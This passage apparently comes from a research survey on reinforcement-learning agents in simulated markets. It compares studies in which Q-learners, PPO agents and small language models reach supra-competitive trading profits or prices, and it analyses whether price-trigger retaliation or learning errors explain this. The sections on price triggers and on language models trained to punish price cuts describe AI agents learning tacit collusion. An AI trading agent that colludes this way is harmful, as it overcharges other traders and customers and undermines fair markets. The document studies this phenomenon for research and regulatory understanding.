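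Early in training the agents choose most of their trades at random. They draw the size of each random trade from a normal distribution whose mean is an even split of the remaining shares, so an agent with 60 shares and six periods left would sell about ten on average. This centres exploration on the joint optimum, which is an obvious possible reason that the agents later end up near it. Under the schedule that Lillo and Macrì give, the chance of a random trade falls from 100% to about 4% by the end of training.

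Each agent also stores up to 15,000 past trades and learns from random samples of them. These trades can cover as many as 1,500 complete sales, so an agent may be learning from trades against a rival whose strategy has since changed.

In each run, Lillo and Macrì trained the networks on 5,000 complete sales, then froze them and tested them on 2,500 more. They did 20 independent runs at each of three levels of volatility (the size of the random price shocks): 10⁻⁹, which is practically zero, 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The Nash schedule is the same at every level because the sellers ignore risk. Volatility matters only because it makes it harder for each seller to tell the other's impact from chance.

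### Between the equilibrium and the joint optimum

Lillo and Macrì chart the distances from the two benchmarks but give no numerical values. In most runs with almost no volatility, both sellers' average costs lie between those of the joint optimum and the Nash equilibrium, often close to the joint optimum. The average schedule sells slightly more at the start than TWAP but less than the Nash schedule.

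At the middle volatility level, both sellers have lower costs than in equilibrium in only about half of the runs. In the others, one seller has lower costs and the other has higher costs. At the highest level, Lillo and Macrì write in one passage that both sellers do better in most runs, and in another that they do so in roughly half. The average schedule stays close to TWAP at every level, but with higher volatility the sellers sell less at the start and more towards the end.

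These averages hide large differences between the two sellers. In nearly every run one sells fast and the other slowly, and the fast one pays less. In the last row of the table for the two-period example, one seller sells 0.6 in the first period and the other 0.4. Their average is the joint optimum of 0.5, yet together they pay more than in the Nash equilibrium. Costs are therefore better evidence than the average schedule of whether the agents do better than equilibrium sellers. With almost no volatility, the costs support the conclusion that they do.

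At the highest volatility, random shocks alone give the cost of one complete sale by a TWAP seller a standard deviation of about $1.70, nearly eight times the $0.22 difference in cost between the Nash schedule and the joint optimum. At the middle volatility, the standard deviation is about $0.17. An agent would need many sales to find out that one schedule is slightly better than another, and its rival's schedule would be changing in the meantime.

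Lillo and Macrì also trained agents at one volatility and tested them at another, with ten runs in each direction. Agents trained with almost no volatility and tested at the highest level mostly paid less than in equilibrium, though in at least one run both sellers paid more. Agents trained at the highest level and tested with almost none also mostly paid less, and the two sellers never both paid more on average in the same run. In both cases the agents' selling schedules resembled those from the volatility they had trained on. The agents appear to have learned something close to a fixed schedule and to have largely kept to it when the volatility changed.

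### The benchmark comes from a slightly different game

Lillo and Macrì take their Nash schedule from Schied and Zhang's formula, but Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, point out that the two markets differ. In Schied and Zhang's market, each seller's temporary impact depends on what both sellers sell at that moment, while in Lillo and Macrì's simulator it depends only on the seller's own trade. Lillo and Macrì acknowledge that the formula comes from a continuous-time model and that their agents' environment differs subtly from it.

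Equilibrium sellers sell faster under the simulator's rule, which charges each seller only for its own trades. In the two-period example, charging each seller for both sellers' trades would lower the equilibrium share sold in the first period from 0.6 to 0.556. If two sellers sell 0.556 first under the original rule, each pays 0.753. They appear to beat the equilibrium cost of 0.760, but they are playing the equilibrium of a market with a different charging rule.

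Koulouris and Campajola found the same effect when they trained agents that choose their whole schedule before the first trade and so cannot react to each other during a sale. In a market like Lillo and Macrì's, these agents paid less than the correct Nash cost, but their schedules were very close to the equilibrium of the market with shared temporary impact.

The error does not overturn Lillo and Macrì's main result. Their benchmark has a lower trading cost than the simulator's true equilibrium, so two sellers who both beat the benchmark also beat the true equilibrium. The error matters more for the control experiments, which test whether an agent learned the best response.

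### Two control experiments

In one control, Lillo and Macrì fixed one seller at the Nash schedule and trained only the other. They expected the learner to settle on the Nash schedule too, since that is its best response, and the schedule it learned did overlap with the Nash schedule at all three levels of volatility. The learner explored around TWAP, as in the main experiment, but still learned to sell much faster at the start. This suggests that neither the exploration rule nor the algorithm forces an agent towards the joint optimum. The main experiment differs in that both sellers are learning.

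However, this control is weaker than it looks, because it has only one run at each level and the fixed seller plays the equilibrium of the market with shared temporary impact. In the two-period example, the best response to a rival who sells 0.556 in the first period is to sell 0.593, so a learner that had found its best response should have sold faster than the fixed seller. Their schedules overlapped, so the learner either imitated the fixed schedule or stopped short of the best response, unless details of the simulator make the difference too small to see.

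Koulouris and Campajola fixed one seller in the same way, and their learner also settled on the fixed seller's schedule. They suggest that the learner cannot tell the two kinds of market apart because the mid price moves the same way in both. That explanation seems incomplete, because the charge differs between the two markets and the learner's reward reflects it.

In the other control, both sellers learned at the same time, but their random trades were centred on the Nash schedule. After ten runs at each volatility, the average schedule was again close to TWAP. If the original exploration rule had pulled the agents towards the joint optimum, the new one should have pulled them towards the equilibrium. Lillo and Macrì report only average schedules for this control, so some runs may again have paired a fast seller with a slow one.

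Together, the controls suggest that concurrent training moves the agents away from the equilibrium, whichever schedule they explore around. A further control with one seller fixed at TWAP would have helped. The two-period example shows that a seller facing such a rival can gain by selling faster. If a lone learner missed that small gain, the same failure could explain why the two agents end up close to the joint optimum, even if interaction between them played no part.

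Koulouris and Campajola's experiments show that concurrent training does not always have this effect. They trained two double deep Q-learning agents with the same three observations and impact parameters, but both sellers traded at the same moment and shared temporary impact. The agents also explored evenly over all permitted quantities, used larger networks and trained for twice as long, at 10,000 complete sales. In ten runs they stayed near the Nash equilibrium, with no stable pattern of both paying less. Because so many things changed at once, we cannot tell which of them kept the agents there.

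When Koulouris and Campajola also gave the agents the history of prices and of their own trades during the current sale, many pairs paid less than the Nash cost. Extending the training in steps from 10,000 to 60,000 sales did not bring them all the way to TWAP or back to the equilibrium. With this algorithm, the outcome depended on what the agents could observe as well as on their learning together.

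### Collusion or a by-product of learning

Lillo and Macrì became more cautious about what to call the result. In the 2024 version, they used "tacit collusion" in the title and reported strong evidence for it, defining it as agents cooperating at the expense of others without any agreement. They dropped the phrase from the title of the version in *Annals of Operations Research*, *Deviations from the Nash Equilibrium in a Two-Player Optimal Execution Game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026). In that abstract, they call the outcome supra-competitive and say only that it might be compatible with tacit collusion.

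The February 2026 revision uses two definitions of collusion. The first, from work by Rama Cont and Wei Xiong on market makers, is based only on results. Sellers collude if no other pair of schedules would give them a lower average cost. Collusion in this sense is the joint optimum, and the agents come close to it. The second, from the economist Joseph Harrington, is based on behaviour. Firms collude if they use strategies that reward one another for keeping to the profitable outcome and punish any firm that departs from it.

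Lillo and Macrì conclude that they cannot call the outcome tacit collusion by Harrington's definition. They see some evidence for it in the fast and slow sellers. When one agent departs from TWAP, the other sells at a different speed, which could be a response to the departure. They do not think this is enough. The game also repeats only because the agents need many rounds to learn, so one cannot simply look for a short departure, a punishment and a return to cooperation. They propose deliberately changing one agent's action and watching how the other responds, a test that Koulouris and Campajola (2026) later ran on sellers with memory in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*.

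Some evidence suggests that the sellers miss the Nash equilibrium as a by-product of learning. To punish a rival during a sale, an agent would have to detect the rival's faster selling from the price and change its own trades in response. Lillo and Macrì's agents mostly kept to the schedule from their training even when the price behaved quite differently in the test. Koulouris and Campajola examined similar agents without memory. At least in the run they show, after the early part of training the network's estimates depended almost entirely on remaining shares and time, and hardly at all on the price. Such an agent follows a timetable, so it cannot punish a rival during a sale.

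This leaves open what happens between sales, while the agents are still learning. Suppose one seller starts selling faster. The other's profits fall, its network adjusts, and its new schedule may make fast selling less attractive. This could keep both sellers near the joint optimum without either having a rule for punishment. Lillo and Macrì's tests cannot detect this process because they freeze both networks before measuring anything.

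Lillo and Macrì also warn that slower selling could harm other traders. In equilibrium the sellers trade heavily at the start, so the price quickly reflects their selling. If they spread their sales evenly, the price takes longer to adjust, and anyone who buys in the meantime pays too much. The simulation does not measure this harm because it includes no other traders, only random price shocks and a rule that turns sales into price changes.

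## Trading profits above the competitive level: collusion or a learning error?

The execution game between the two sellers ended after ten periods, but informed traders in a Kyle market may meet again in every period, each time with new private information. A trader that orders less today leaves more profit for the others, and it can expect them to react if it starts ordering more. Traders may therefore earn more than in the Nash equilibrium because each would lose from that reaction. They may also earn more by mistake, if they all underestimate the profit from a larger order. Their profits can look the same in both cases.

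### What two informed traders gain by holding back

In the Kyle market with two informed traders, variances of 1 and v = 1, the equilibrium value of λ is √2/3, or about 0.47. If λ stays fixed at that value and the traders order B in total, together they expect to earn B(1 − λB). This is highest at B = 1/(2λ) = 1.06, or 0.53 each, compared with 0.71 each in the Nash equilibrium. Each trader then expects to earn 1/(8λ) = 0.265, which is 9/8 of the Nash profit of 1/(9λ) = 0.236.

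| Outcome | A's order | B's order | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Joint optimum | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| A alone deviates | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

If the traders met only once, A would deviate and gain 0.033. Suppose instead that they meet in every period, and B answers any deviation by ordering the Nash quantity forever. If A deviates, it gains 0.033 once and then loses 0.029 in each later period. If profits one period later count ρ times as much, those losses add up to 0.029 × ρ/(1 − ρ). This exceeds the gain once ρ is above 0.53, the threshold Tran and Yu also give. At ρ = 0.95, the losses are worth about 17 times the gain.

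Traders who hold back less need less patience to keep doing so. The same threat sustains orders of 0.62 each, halfway between the two benchmarks, once ρ is above 0.27. With patient traders, every order from 0.53 to 0.71 can therefore be part of an equilibrium of the repeated game. This is an instance of the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can see what the others did, any outcome can be an equilibrium provided it gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, a problem known as equilibrium selection.

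The details of training determine which outcome learning traders reach, because they do not choose from a list of equilibria. A learner that counts only the current period's profit (ρ = 0) has no reason to avoid later retaliation. Noise makes one trader's deviation hard for the others to detect. With little exploration, starting values also matter, because an order whose table entry starts too low may never be tried often enough to correct the estimate.

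The gain from collusion depends on the market makers too. If they reset λ to fit the traders' behaviour, they raise it to 0.50 when informed traders trade less. At the joint optimum, each trader then submits an order of 0.50 and earns only 6% more than at the Nash equilibrium.

### Two Q-learners and a new asset every period

Dou and colleagues circulated drafts of their study in July 2024 and March 2025. By the time the NBER version came out in July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit the study. Each period of their simulations has a new asset, and two informed traders know its value in advance. As in Kyle's model, there are noise traders and a market maker. The simulations also include information-insensitive investors, who ignore news and buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above.

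In the main setting, these investors' demand falls by 500 units for every unit that the price rises. The market maker wants to avoid holding a large position, so it sets a price at which these investors take the other side of the orders, and the price moves by about 1/500 for each unit of order flow. If there are few such investors, the market maker mostly tries to match the price to the asset's value, as in the original Kyle market.

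With a price impact of 1/500, a trader's Nash order is about 167 units for each unit by which the asset's value exceeds its average, while the order that maximizes the traders' joint profit is 125. Dou and colleagues compare noise orders with standard deviations of 0.1, which is negligible next to these orders, and 100.

Each trader uses a Q-learning table with 3,100 situations, defined by the last price, the last asset value and the current value, and can choose among 15 orders in each. The learning rate is 0.01, ρ is 0.95 and exploration fades so slowly that each order gets more than a million random trials on average. Every experiment consists of 1,000 separate simulations, each of which runs until neither trader's best choices have changed for a million periods. This takes between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

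Dou and colleagues report their main result as a profit index, which is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the profit of the joint optimum. The average index is between 0 and 1 at every level of noise they tried. It is high when noise is very low, falls as noise increases and then rises again. They attribute the high values at low and high noise to different causes.

### Price triggers when prices are clear

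In 1984, economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described how firms could sustain a cartel without seeing one another's actions. Traders can apply the same idea through a price-trigger strategy. They all order cautiously as long as the price stays close to what cautious trading would produce. If the price moves further away, they all switch to their Nash orders for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. Traders that value future profits therefore have a reason not to trigger the switch.

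Collusion through price triggers works only if traders can detect a deviation from the price. In the low-noise market, a trader that abandons the joint optimum for its best response adds about 62 units to its order per unit of value, hundreds of times the standard deviation of the noise. Tran and Yu calculate that the same deviation in the original Kyle market adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reducing the noise there doesn't help, because informed traders shrink their orders in proportion. Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers cannot sustain collusion if there is too much noise or too few information-insensitive investors.

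A Q-learner has no model of its rival, so it cannot plan any of this. Dou and colleagues explain how it might get there anyway:

1. Early on, both traders order at random. Large orders earn the most against a random rival, so their table entries end up highest.
2. As exploration fades, both traders choose large orders. Prices move a long way in every period, and the entries for situations that follow a large price move fall to around the Nash level.
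3. Now and then the last price moved only a little. A large order in that situation leads straight back to the less profitable one, so its entry keeps falling while the traders use it. Eventually it drops below the entry for a small order.
4. Both traders then choose small orders after a small price move, which keeps the next price move small and raises the entries for small orders.

After a large price move, large orders still have the highest learned value, so the traders respond to a deviation by trading heavily. This works as a punishment, although nothing in the algorithm represents punishment.

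At a noise level of 0.1, the average profit index is about 0.75, and the traders earn about 10% more than in the Nash equilibrium. When Dou and colleagues forced one trader to order more for a single period, that trader gained and its rival lost. In the next period both traded equally aggressively and earned less than usual. Shocks to the noise orders produced the pattern one would expect of a trigger. A shock of 0.25% of a trader's usual order did not affect later trading, while shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading, mostly for one period and weakly for a second.

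The index is weaker evidence than it looks because the 15 permitted orders run only from slightly below the joint optimum to slightly above the Nash order. Two traders that always ordered the midpoint would score exactly 0.75, and two that picked from the 15 orders at random would score about 0.68. But this menu of orders does not produce the result on its own. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from what the traders observe, the same kind of learner with the same menu scored zero. The traders evidently need to see the last price to earn more than the Nash profit, as they would if they were using price triggers.

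Their strategies are still not an equilibrium in the strict sense. Dou and colleagues acknowledge this and report numerical tests in which no small deviation is profitable.

### How noise makes good orders look bad

At a noise level of 100, forcing one trader to deviate has no effect on the other, because the price is too noisy a signal of the rival's last order for a trigger strategy to work. The traders still avoid aggressive orders, and each earns about 54 per period on average, the same as at low noise. Dou and colleagues attribute this to what they call over-pruning, in which learners drop aggressive orders from consideration after bad luck and rarely find out that doing so was a mistake.

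For example, suppose a learner in a Kyle market with unit variances considers only the current period's profit, its rival orders 0.71 and the asset's value is v = 1. The learner's table has the correct entries, 0.236 for an order of 0.71 and 0.221 for an order of 0.53, so it orders 0.71. In one period, noise traders happen to buy two units, the price rises above the asset's value and the learner loses 0.43. With a learning rate of 0.15, the entry for 0.71 falls to 0.136, which is below the entry for 0.53, so the learner switches to the smaller order.

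From then on, the learner sends the larger order only when it explores. Each try corrects 15% of the error on average, so it takes about a dozen tries to make the larger order look better again. If exploration has almost stopped, the learner may never make them. If the noise traders had sold two units instead, the entry for 0.71 would have risen to 0.336. The learner would have kept sending that order, and ordinary profits would have brought the entry back down. Entries that are too low therefore tend to stay wrong for longer than entries that are too high.

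Bad luck also affects small orders, but less, because the effect of noise on profit is proportional to order size. Its standard deviation is 0.33 for an order of 0.71 and 0.25 for an order of 0.53. Over a long training run, the orders that survive are therefore mostly small. If both traders make this mistake, both earn more than in the Nash equilibrium.

The size of the error depends on the learning rate α. When a learner keeps using an order, the order's entry fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of √(α/(2 − α)) times that of the profit. For an order of 0.71, that is 0.095 at a learning rate of 0.15 and 0.024 at a rate of 0.01. The true difference between the two orders is only 0.015, so the learner can easily rank them wrongly even at the lower rate.

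The experiments with high noise fit this account. In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, the profit index is about 0.7 with a learning rate of 0.01 and between 0.1 and 0.2 at 0.001. Changing ρ makes hardly any difference, as expected if no trader is holding back to protect later profits. At low noise, the index rises with ρ.

A rival can exploit a mistake of this kind. When one trader learns at a rate of 0.001 and the other at 0.1, the slower learner has a profit index of 1.2, more than it would earn at the joint optimum, and the other has 0.1. If both learn at 0.1, each has about 0.8. Dou and colleagues suggest that traders might still settle on poor algorithms, since competing to improve them would leave everyone with less profit. In one of their experiments, the learners chose their own learning rates and settled on high ones. But in a real firm, engineers would probably set the learning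 rate, and each firm would have good reason to lower its own.

### Forcing a trader to deviate

Tran and Yu object to calling this collusion because they agree with Harrington that collusion requires punishing those who deviate. Their collusion index places the traders' total order on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium and 1 is the joint optimum, and does not measure punishment. With λ fixed at its Nash value, a total order of 1.20 gives an index of (1.20 − 1.41)/(1.06 − 1.41), or about 0.6, whatever led the traders to it.

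A language model in their experiments shows how misleading this can be. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, by having it trade against copies of itself, and it learned to order exactly the value v in its prompt. Nash orders grow in proportion to the noise, but an order of v doesn't depend on the noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, ordering v is close to the joint optimum, with an index of 1.18 and profits 1.15 times the Nash profit. At a standard deviation of 1, a separately trained model that also ordered v had an index of −1.62, which means that it traded far more heavily than Nash traders would. It also ordered the same amount when it was the only informed trader in the market.

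To test whether any agent enforces a high profit, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including each agent's memory and all future random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to deviate for a single period, usually to its best response, and then run both versions for several more periods. Any difference between the versions comes from the deviation, apart from small computing differences in some language models. They record how the rival's orders change and whether the deviating agent earns more in total than in the original.

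The test was applied to Q-learners in a Kyle market with unit variances, where the market maker keeps re-estimating λ. Over 600 simulations, the learners' orders moved 0.86 of the way from the Nash order to the joint optimum, but the learners captured only about 0.46 of the extra profit. When one trader deviated, the other's orders did not change (−0.000 ± 0.003). The deviation gained 0.053, or 23% of a period's Nash profit, so the learners were missing profit they could have earned by deviating.

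Three further checks point to over-pruning. Learners that count only the current period's profit, and so cannot be avoiding retaliation, held back even more, with an index of 1.24. A single learner with no rival also traded too little, by about 0.91 times the square root of the learning rate, or roughly a third at the rate of 0.15 that Tran and Yu use. When they updated the entries for all orders in every period, using what each order would have earned, the index fell to −0.10, close to the Nash equilibrium.

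The test would miss traders that punish only repeated deviations. It also has little power if traders see only the total order flow in a noisy market, where even language models explicitly told to punish deviations barely responded. These limits don't weaken the result for the Q-learners much, because the deviation was profitable and the other checks explain why they didn't make it.

The two studies therefore agree on what happens in noisy markets and differ mainly over whether to call it collusion. Dou and colleagues count an outcome as collusive if traders earn more than the Nash profit and each could gain for one period by a deviation that costs the others, whether or not anyone would punish that deviation. The distinction matters in practice because a regulator could remove over-pruning by requiring better learning methods, but this would not necessarily break up a cartel that relies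 on punishment.

### The disagreement over low noise

The studies disagree about what happens in the low-noise market of Dou and colleagues. Tran and Yu trained Q-learners there and found that the rival responded only weakly to a forced deviation, raising its order per unit of value by 0.41 ± 0.15. The deviation was still profitable, with a gain of 0.57 ± 0.05 compared with a Nash profit of 55.6 per period.

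Some of these results support the price-trigger account. The response was positive in all five training runs, significantly so in three, and learners that ignored future profits showed none (−0.02 ± 0.09), so forward-looking learners do seem to learn some kind of retaliation. The gain from deviating was also only about 1% of a period's Nash profit, whereas a best response to a rival at the joint optimum would earn an extra 14% in the period of the deviation. The traders were therefore close to a point where deviating is no longer profitable.

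However, the response is tiny. If Tran and Yu report it in the same units as the profits, it is about a quarter of 1% of the Nash order of 167. A threat that small seems unlikely to hold a cartel together. With a profit index of 0.28, their learners also had much less collusive profit to protect.

| | Dou and colleagues | Tran and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Orders to choose from | 15, from just below the joint optimum to just above Nash | 31, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the largest Nash order |
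| Possible asset values | 10 | 5 |
| Profit index | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Rival after a forced deviation | As aggressive as the deviating trader in the next period | Slightly larger order |

The learning rate could explain much of the difference. Dou and colleagues also ran their low-noise market with both traders learning at a rate of 0.1, and the profit index fell to about 0.3, very close to Tran and Yu's result. The index in this market ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 as they varied the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades. Price triggers emerged most reliably when the learning rate and that speed were in balance.

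The menu of orders probably matters as well. Tran and Yu's menu has wide gaps, so for small asset values the Nash order and the joint optimum are only one step apart. Their learners also explore orders that are in the wrong direction or far above the Nash level, which makes early training much more chaotic. Neither study moves from one design to the other by changing these settings one at a time, so we cannot say which setting is responsible.

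The experiments of Dou and colleagues are good evidence that Q-learners can learn price triggers, and their control for the last price is the strongest part of that evidence. Tran and Yu's results suggest that this learning depends on careful tuning. Hao Yang of the Swiss Finance Institute, who discussed the work of Dou and colleagues at a workshop, doubted that firms train for as long as the experiments did and pointed out that market conditions vary a lot between episodes. At one trading period per second, even the shortest runs, of 20 million periods, would take more than three years of US trading hours.

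### Learners that do punish

The evidence that Q-learners enforce high prices is clearer in a different game, which Emilio Calvano and colleagues used in 2020. Two firms repeatedly set prices for similar products, and customers shift gradually towards the cheaper one as the price gap widens. Each firm sees the other's last price exactly, so noise cannot hide a deviation. When Tran and Yu forced one Q-learning firm to cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much in the next period, making the first cut unprofitable. Some reaction to a rival's price is normal competition, but a firm maximising only its current profit would have cut its price by just 0.29 to 0.44 times the first cut.

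Tran and Yu also trained small language models in this game. Their method compared the profits following each answer with the average for a group of sessions that shared the same random draws. The models played against copies of themselves or against one of two scripted rivals. One played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last price. The other, the cheater, undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods unless the model answered with a costly price war. After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with its own copy and forced one of the two firms to cut its price by 10%.

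| Trained against | Profit relative to Nash | Other firm's cut, per unit of the forced cut | Effect on the cutting firm, in Nash profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| The cheater (first run) | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The model trained against tit-for-tat learned to keep its price high, because the rival copied every cut. It did not learn how to respond to a cut, because the rival never cut first. Two copies of this model therefore charge high prices that either could profitably undercut. The model trained against the cheater learned to match its rival's last price, which enforces high prices when it meets its own copy. Someone looking only at prices and profits could not tell the two pairs of copies apart.

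This enforcement was unreliable. Tran and Yu trained nine models against the cheater with different random seeds, and in only four did the copies keep prices high and make a 10% cut unprofitable. In three others, prices stayed high but the cut was profitable, and in the remaining two, the copies undercut each other until the high prices were gone. The 95% interval for the share of successes runs from 14% to 79%. Even in the better runs, a 5% cut tended to be profitable.

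None of the nine language models learned to answer a cheating rival with a price war, although doing so would have been profitable and would have deterred the cheater. Each model tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheating rival. Q-learners, which try every price at random, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs when they had thirty times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 with the same amount. Tran and Yu then replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training. All four models trained this way learned to start price wars, but only one pair of copies used them to make it unprofitable to cut 10% from the high price they had settled on.

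### Market makers without a benchmark

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, report competition without collusion, but they trained their market makers one at a time. They trained the first, A, while another program varied the volatility and the flow of orders to make trading difficult. They then froze A and trained a second market maker, B1, against it with PPO. Neither observed the other's quotes, and the mid price moved at random whatever they did.

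When A and B1 trade together, B1 wins 63% of the orders and earns 275, while A earns 193. Their total of 467 is less than the 506 that A earns alone, and the average spread is narrower than when A trades alone. Wang and colleagues find no evidence of collusion, and suggest that the agents could not collude because they could not influence the market price.

That explanation is doubtful, since market makers can collude by keeping their spreads wide, and these agents choose their own quotes. A was also frozen, so it could not learn to retaliate. Most importantly, Wang and colleagues did not calculate a Nash equilibrium or a joint optimum, so it is unclear whether the spreads were competitive. When they paired B1 with a copy of itself, the two quoted almost the same prices as B1 does alone, split the orders evenly and earned 442 in total, against 437 for B1 alone. Two market makers that had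 agreed not to undercut each other might produce very similar numbers.

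## An informed trader, a buyer and market makers trained together in one simulator

In ABIDES-MARL, which Cheridito and colleagues presented in November 2025 and later revised, an informed trader, a buyer with a deadline and up to 20 market makers learn at the same time, and their orders and quotes determine the price. Wang and colleagues instead trained market makers one after another, in a market where the market makers did not affect the price. The buyer in ABIDES-MARL faces the same kind of problem as Lillo and Macrì's sellers, but its price impact depends on what the market makers have learned rather than on a fixed formula.

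### One pause for all the learners

ABIDES-MARL extends *ABIDES*, an older simulator described by Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in which tens of thousands of agents trade through one exchange, with an adjustable network delay between any two of them. The simulator is event-driven, meaning it keeps a list of coming events, such as the arrival of an order or an agent's next turn, and processes them in chronological order. ABIDES-Gym, a later extension, connected ABIDES to standard reinforcement-learning software. When the learning agent has to decide, the simulation pauses, gives the agent its observation and resumes with the chosen action.

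With two learners, this arrangement leaks information. Suppose agents A and B are both due to act at noon and the simulator happens to process A first. It pauses for A, which buys 100 shares and pushes up the price. When it then pauses for B, B's observation already includes the higher price. B can learn to react to an order that A was supposed to send at the same moment, and part of B's profit will come from being processed second.

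ABIDES-MARL records each learner's observations without pausing the simulation, and a single stop signal then pauses it for all learners at once. The learning software receives all the observations together and returns all the actions together. The prices and quotes that agents observe come from the previous period, so they contain no information from the current one. Before they quote, market makers learn the current total order flow, as in Kyle's market, but not who sent which order.

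### What each trader earns

Each episode is a 20-period market. In training, the asset's true value v comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The opening price can be anywhere between 50% and 150% of v, and prices can never leave that range. The noise traders' total order in a period has a standard deviation of 50.

The informed trader knows v and earns the difference between v and the price on every unit. The buyer must acquire 1,000 units at the market price. In each period, it also incurs an inventory penalty of φ times the square of the quantity it still has to buy, with φ set to 0, 0.01 or 0.1. A larger φ increases the penalty for waiting. Any quantity left unbought at the end incurs a penalty of ten times its square.

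All the learners use independent PPO and small neural networks with two layers of 64 units. Cheridito and colleagues tried two kinds of policy, linear and flexible, for the informed trader and the market makers. With linear policies, which copy the form of Kyle's solution, the informed trader's network sets only a number β, and the trader orders β times the gap between v and the last price. Each market maker's network sets only a number λ, and its quote moves by λ for each unit of order flow. With flexible policies, the networks set the order or the quote directly. The buyer's network always sets the fraction of the remaining quantity to buy.

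The platform supports price-time priority, but in these experiments the simulator splits the total order among all the market makers, giving a larger share to those whose quotes move less. Every trader pays the same average price. A market maker's reward is the number of units it handles times the difference between its own quote and that average.

For example, suppose traders buy 30 units in total and two market makers have λ values of 2 and 4. The first handles 20 units and raises its quote by 60, while the second handles 10 units and raises its quote by 120. The average price across the 30 units rises by 80. The first market maker's reward is 20 × (60 − 80) = −400 and the second's is 10 × (120 − 80) = 400. The rewards always add up to zero, and Cheridito and colleagues use this property in place of Kyle's assumption that competition drives market makers' profits to zero.

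Market makers have different incentives under the two conditions. In ABIDES-MARL, their rewards do not include v, and the market maker that moved the price further won. According to the formula, a market maker gains by raising its λ unless it already handles more than 75% of the orders in a market with two market makers, or 52.5% in a market with 20. The gain is much smaller in a large group. If all the market makers have a λ of 2 and one doubles it, that one earns 400 on an order of 30 units when there are two market makers, but only 45 when there are 20.

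Market makers in ABIDES-MARL also cannot lose money as a group to the informed trader. The informed trader settles its position at v with an unspecified outside party, while the market makers settle theirs at the average price, so its profit costs them nothing. *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) simulates a market where informed trading does cost market makers money. They learn to quote in an order book while some of the incoming orders lean towards the true value, and they keep the resulting cash and inventory. Informed orders hurt them most when few orders were informed. As the informed share grew, their profits tended to rise because prices tracked the value more closely. Market makers in ABIDES-MARL cannot face this trade-off between losses to informed orders and more accurate prices. The market makers in the 2026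 study also shared information during training, so it does not test independent learning.

### When training stops changing the policies

Cheridito and colleagues treat a round of training as a learning operator that maps all the agents' current policies to new ones. In each round, the agents trade with one another, and then each policy gets a PPO update using only that agent's own data. The policies are at a stationary point if another round leaves them unchanged, apart from sampling noise.

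A stationary point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Training can only reach policies that the network can express, so a linear trader that has found its best β may still be missing a more profitable nonlinear strategy. PPO also changes the policy in small steps, so it can settle on one that is better than any similar policy but much worse than a very different one. Finally, each update depends on the actions the agent tried. If they all earned about the same, the policy stays where it is, even if an untried action would earn far more.

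Independent PPO has no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium, and even weaker goals can be hard to reach. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, study coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random plan assigns everyone's actions and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Under a standard type of assumption in complexity theory, they prove that no fast method for independent learners gets very close to such an equilibrium in every game. The result concerns the hardest games with no fixed end, so it does not show that learning must fail in a 20-period market.

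With no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, Cheridito and colleagues regard an outcome as resembling one if training from different random seeds leads to similar results. This test would detect agents that are still cycling or a market that can settle in several ways, but not an error that the training method produces every time. For example, the two Kyle traders who trained against randomly exploring rivals would learn the same wrong order of 1.06 with any seed.

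Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, found an error of this kind. They used independent PPO to train three market makers, one of which received a private signal about where the price was heading. They ran ten seeds for 10 million steps each, and the uninformed market makers ended with nearly the same spread every time. They then froze two of the market makers and continued training one of the uninformed ones from its existing policy. Its profit per episode changed by between −6.2 and +4.7, so the extra training brought no clear gain.

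The outcome had now passed both a repeatability test and a retraining test. But Oberle and colleagues then replaced a market maker with one that had first trained without seeing its rivals' quotes, and trained the replacement further against the same frozen opponents. It earned 12 to 25 more per episode than the original, which had earned roughly 39 to 46. Most of the improvement came from holding smaller positions. Oberle and colleagues conclude that the original policies were a stable point of learning but not a Nash equilibrium. A retraining test can therefore miss a large gain if it starts from the policy being tested.

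The agents in ABIDES-MARL also trained far less. Each made 20,000 decisions, over 1,000 episodes of 20 periods, while each of Oberle and colleagues' runs had 500 times as many steps.

### Whether prices find the true value

In the first test, Cheridito and colleagues trained the informed trader and the market makers without the buyer, then ran 30 test episodes with v fixed at 1,000 and the market opening at either 700 or 1,300. They measured how quickly the price approaches v by estimating what fraction of the gap remains from one period to the next. If 74.5% remains, the gap has a half-life of about 2.4 periods. The table gives half-lives in periods, with a hidden or visible book of quotes.

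| Policies | Market makers | Book | Opening at 700 | Opening at 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | Hidden | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Linear | 20 | Visible | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Linear | 2 | Hidden | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Linear | 2 | Visible | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Flexible | 20 | Hidden | 145 | 11.8 |
| Flexible | 20 | Visible | 17.6 | None: the gap grows |
| Flexible | 2 | Hidden | 0.2 | 0.3 |
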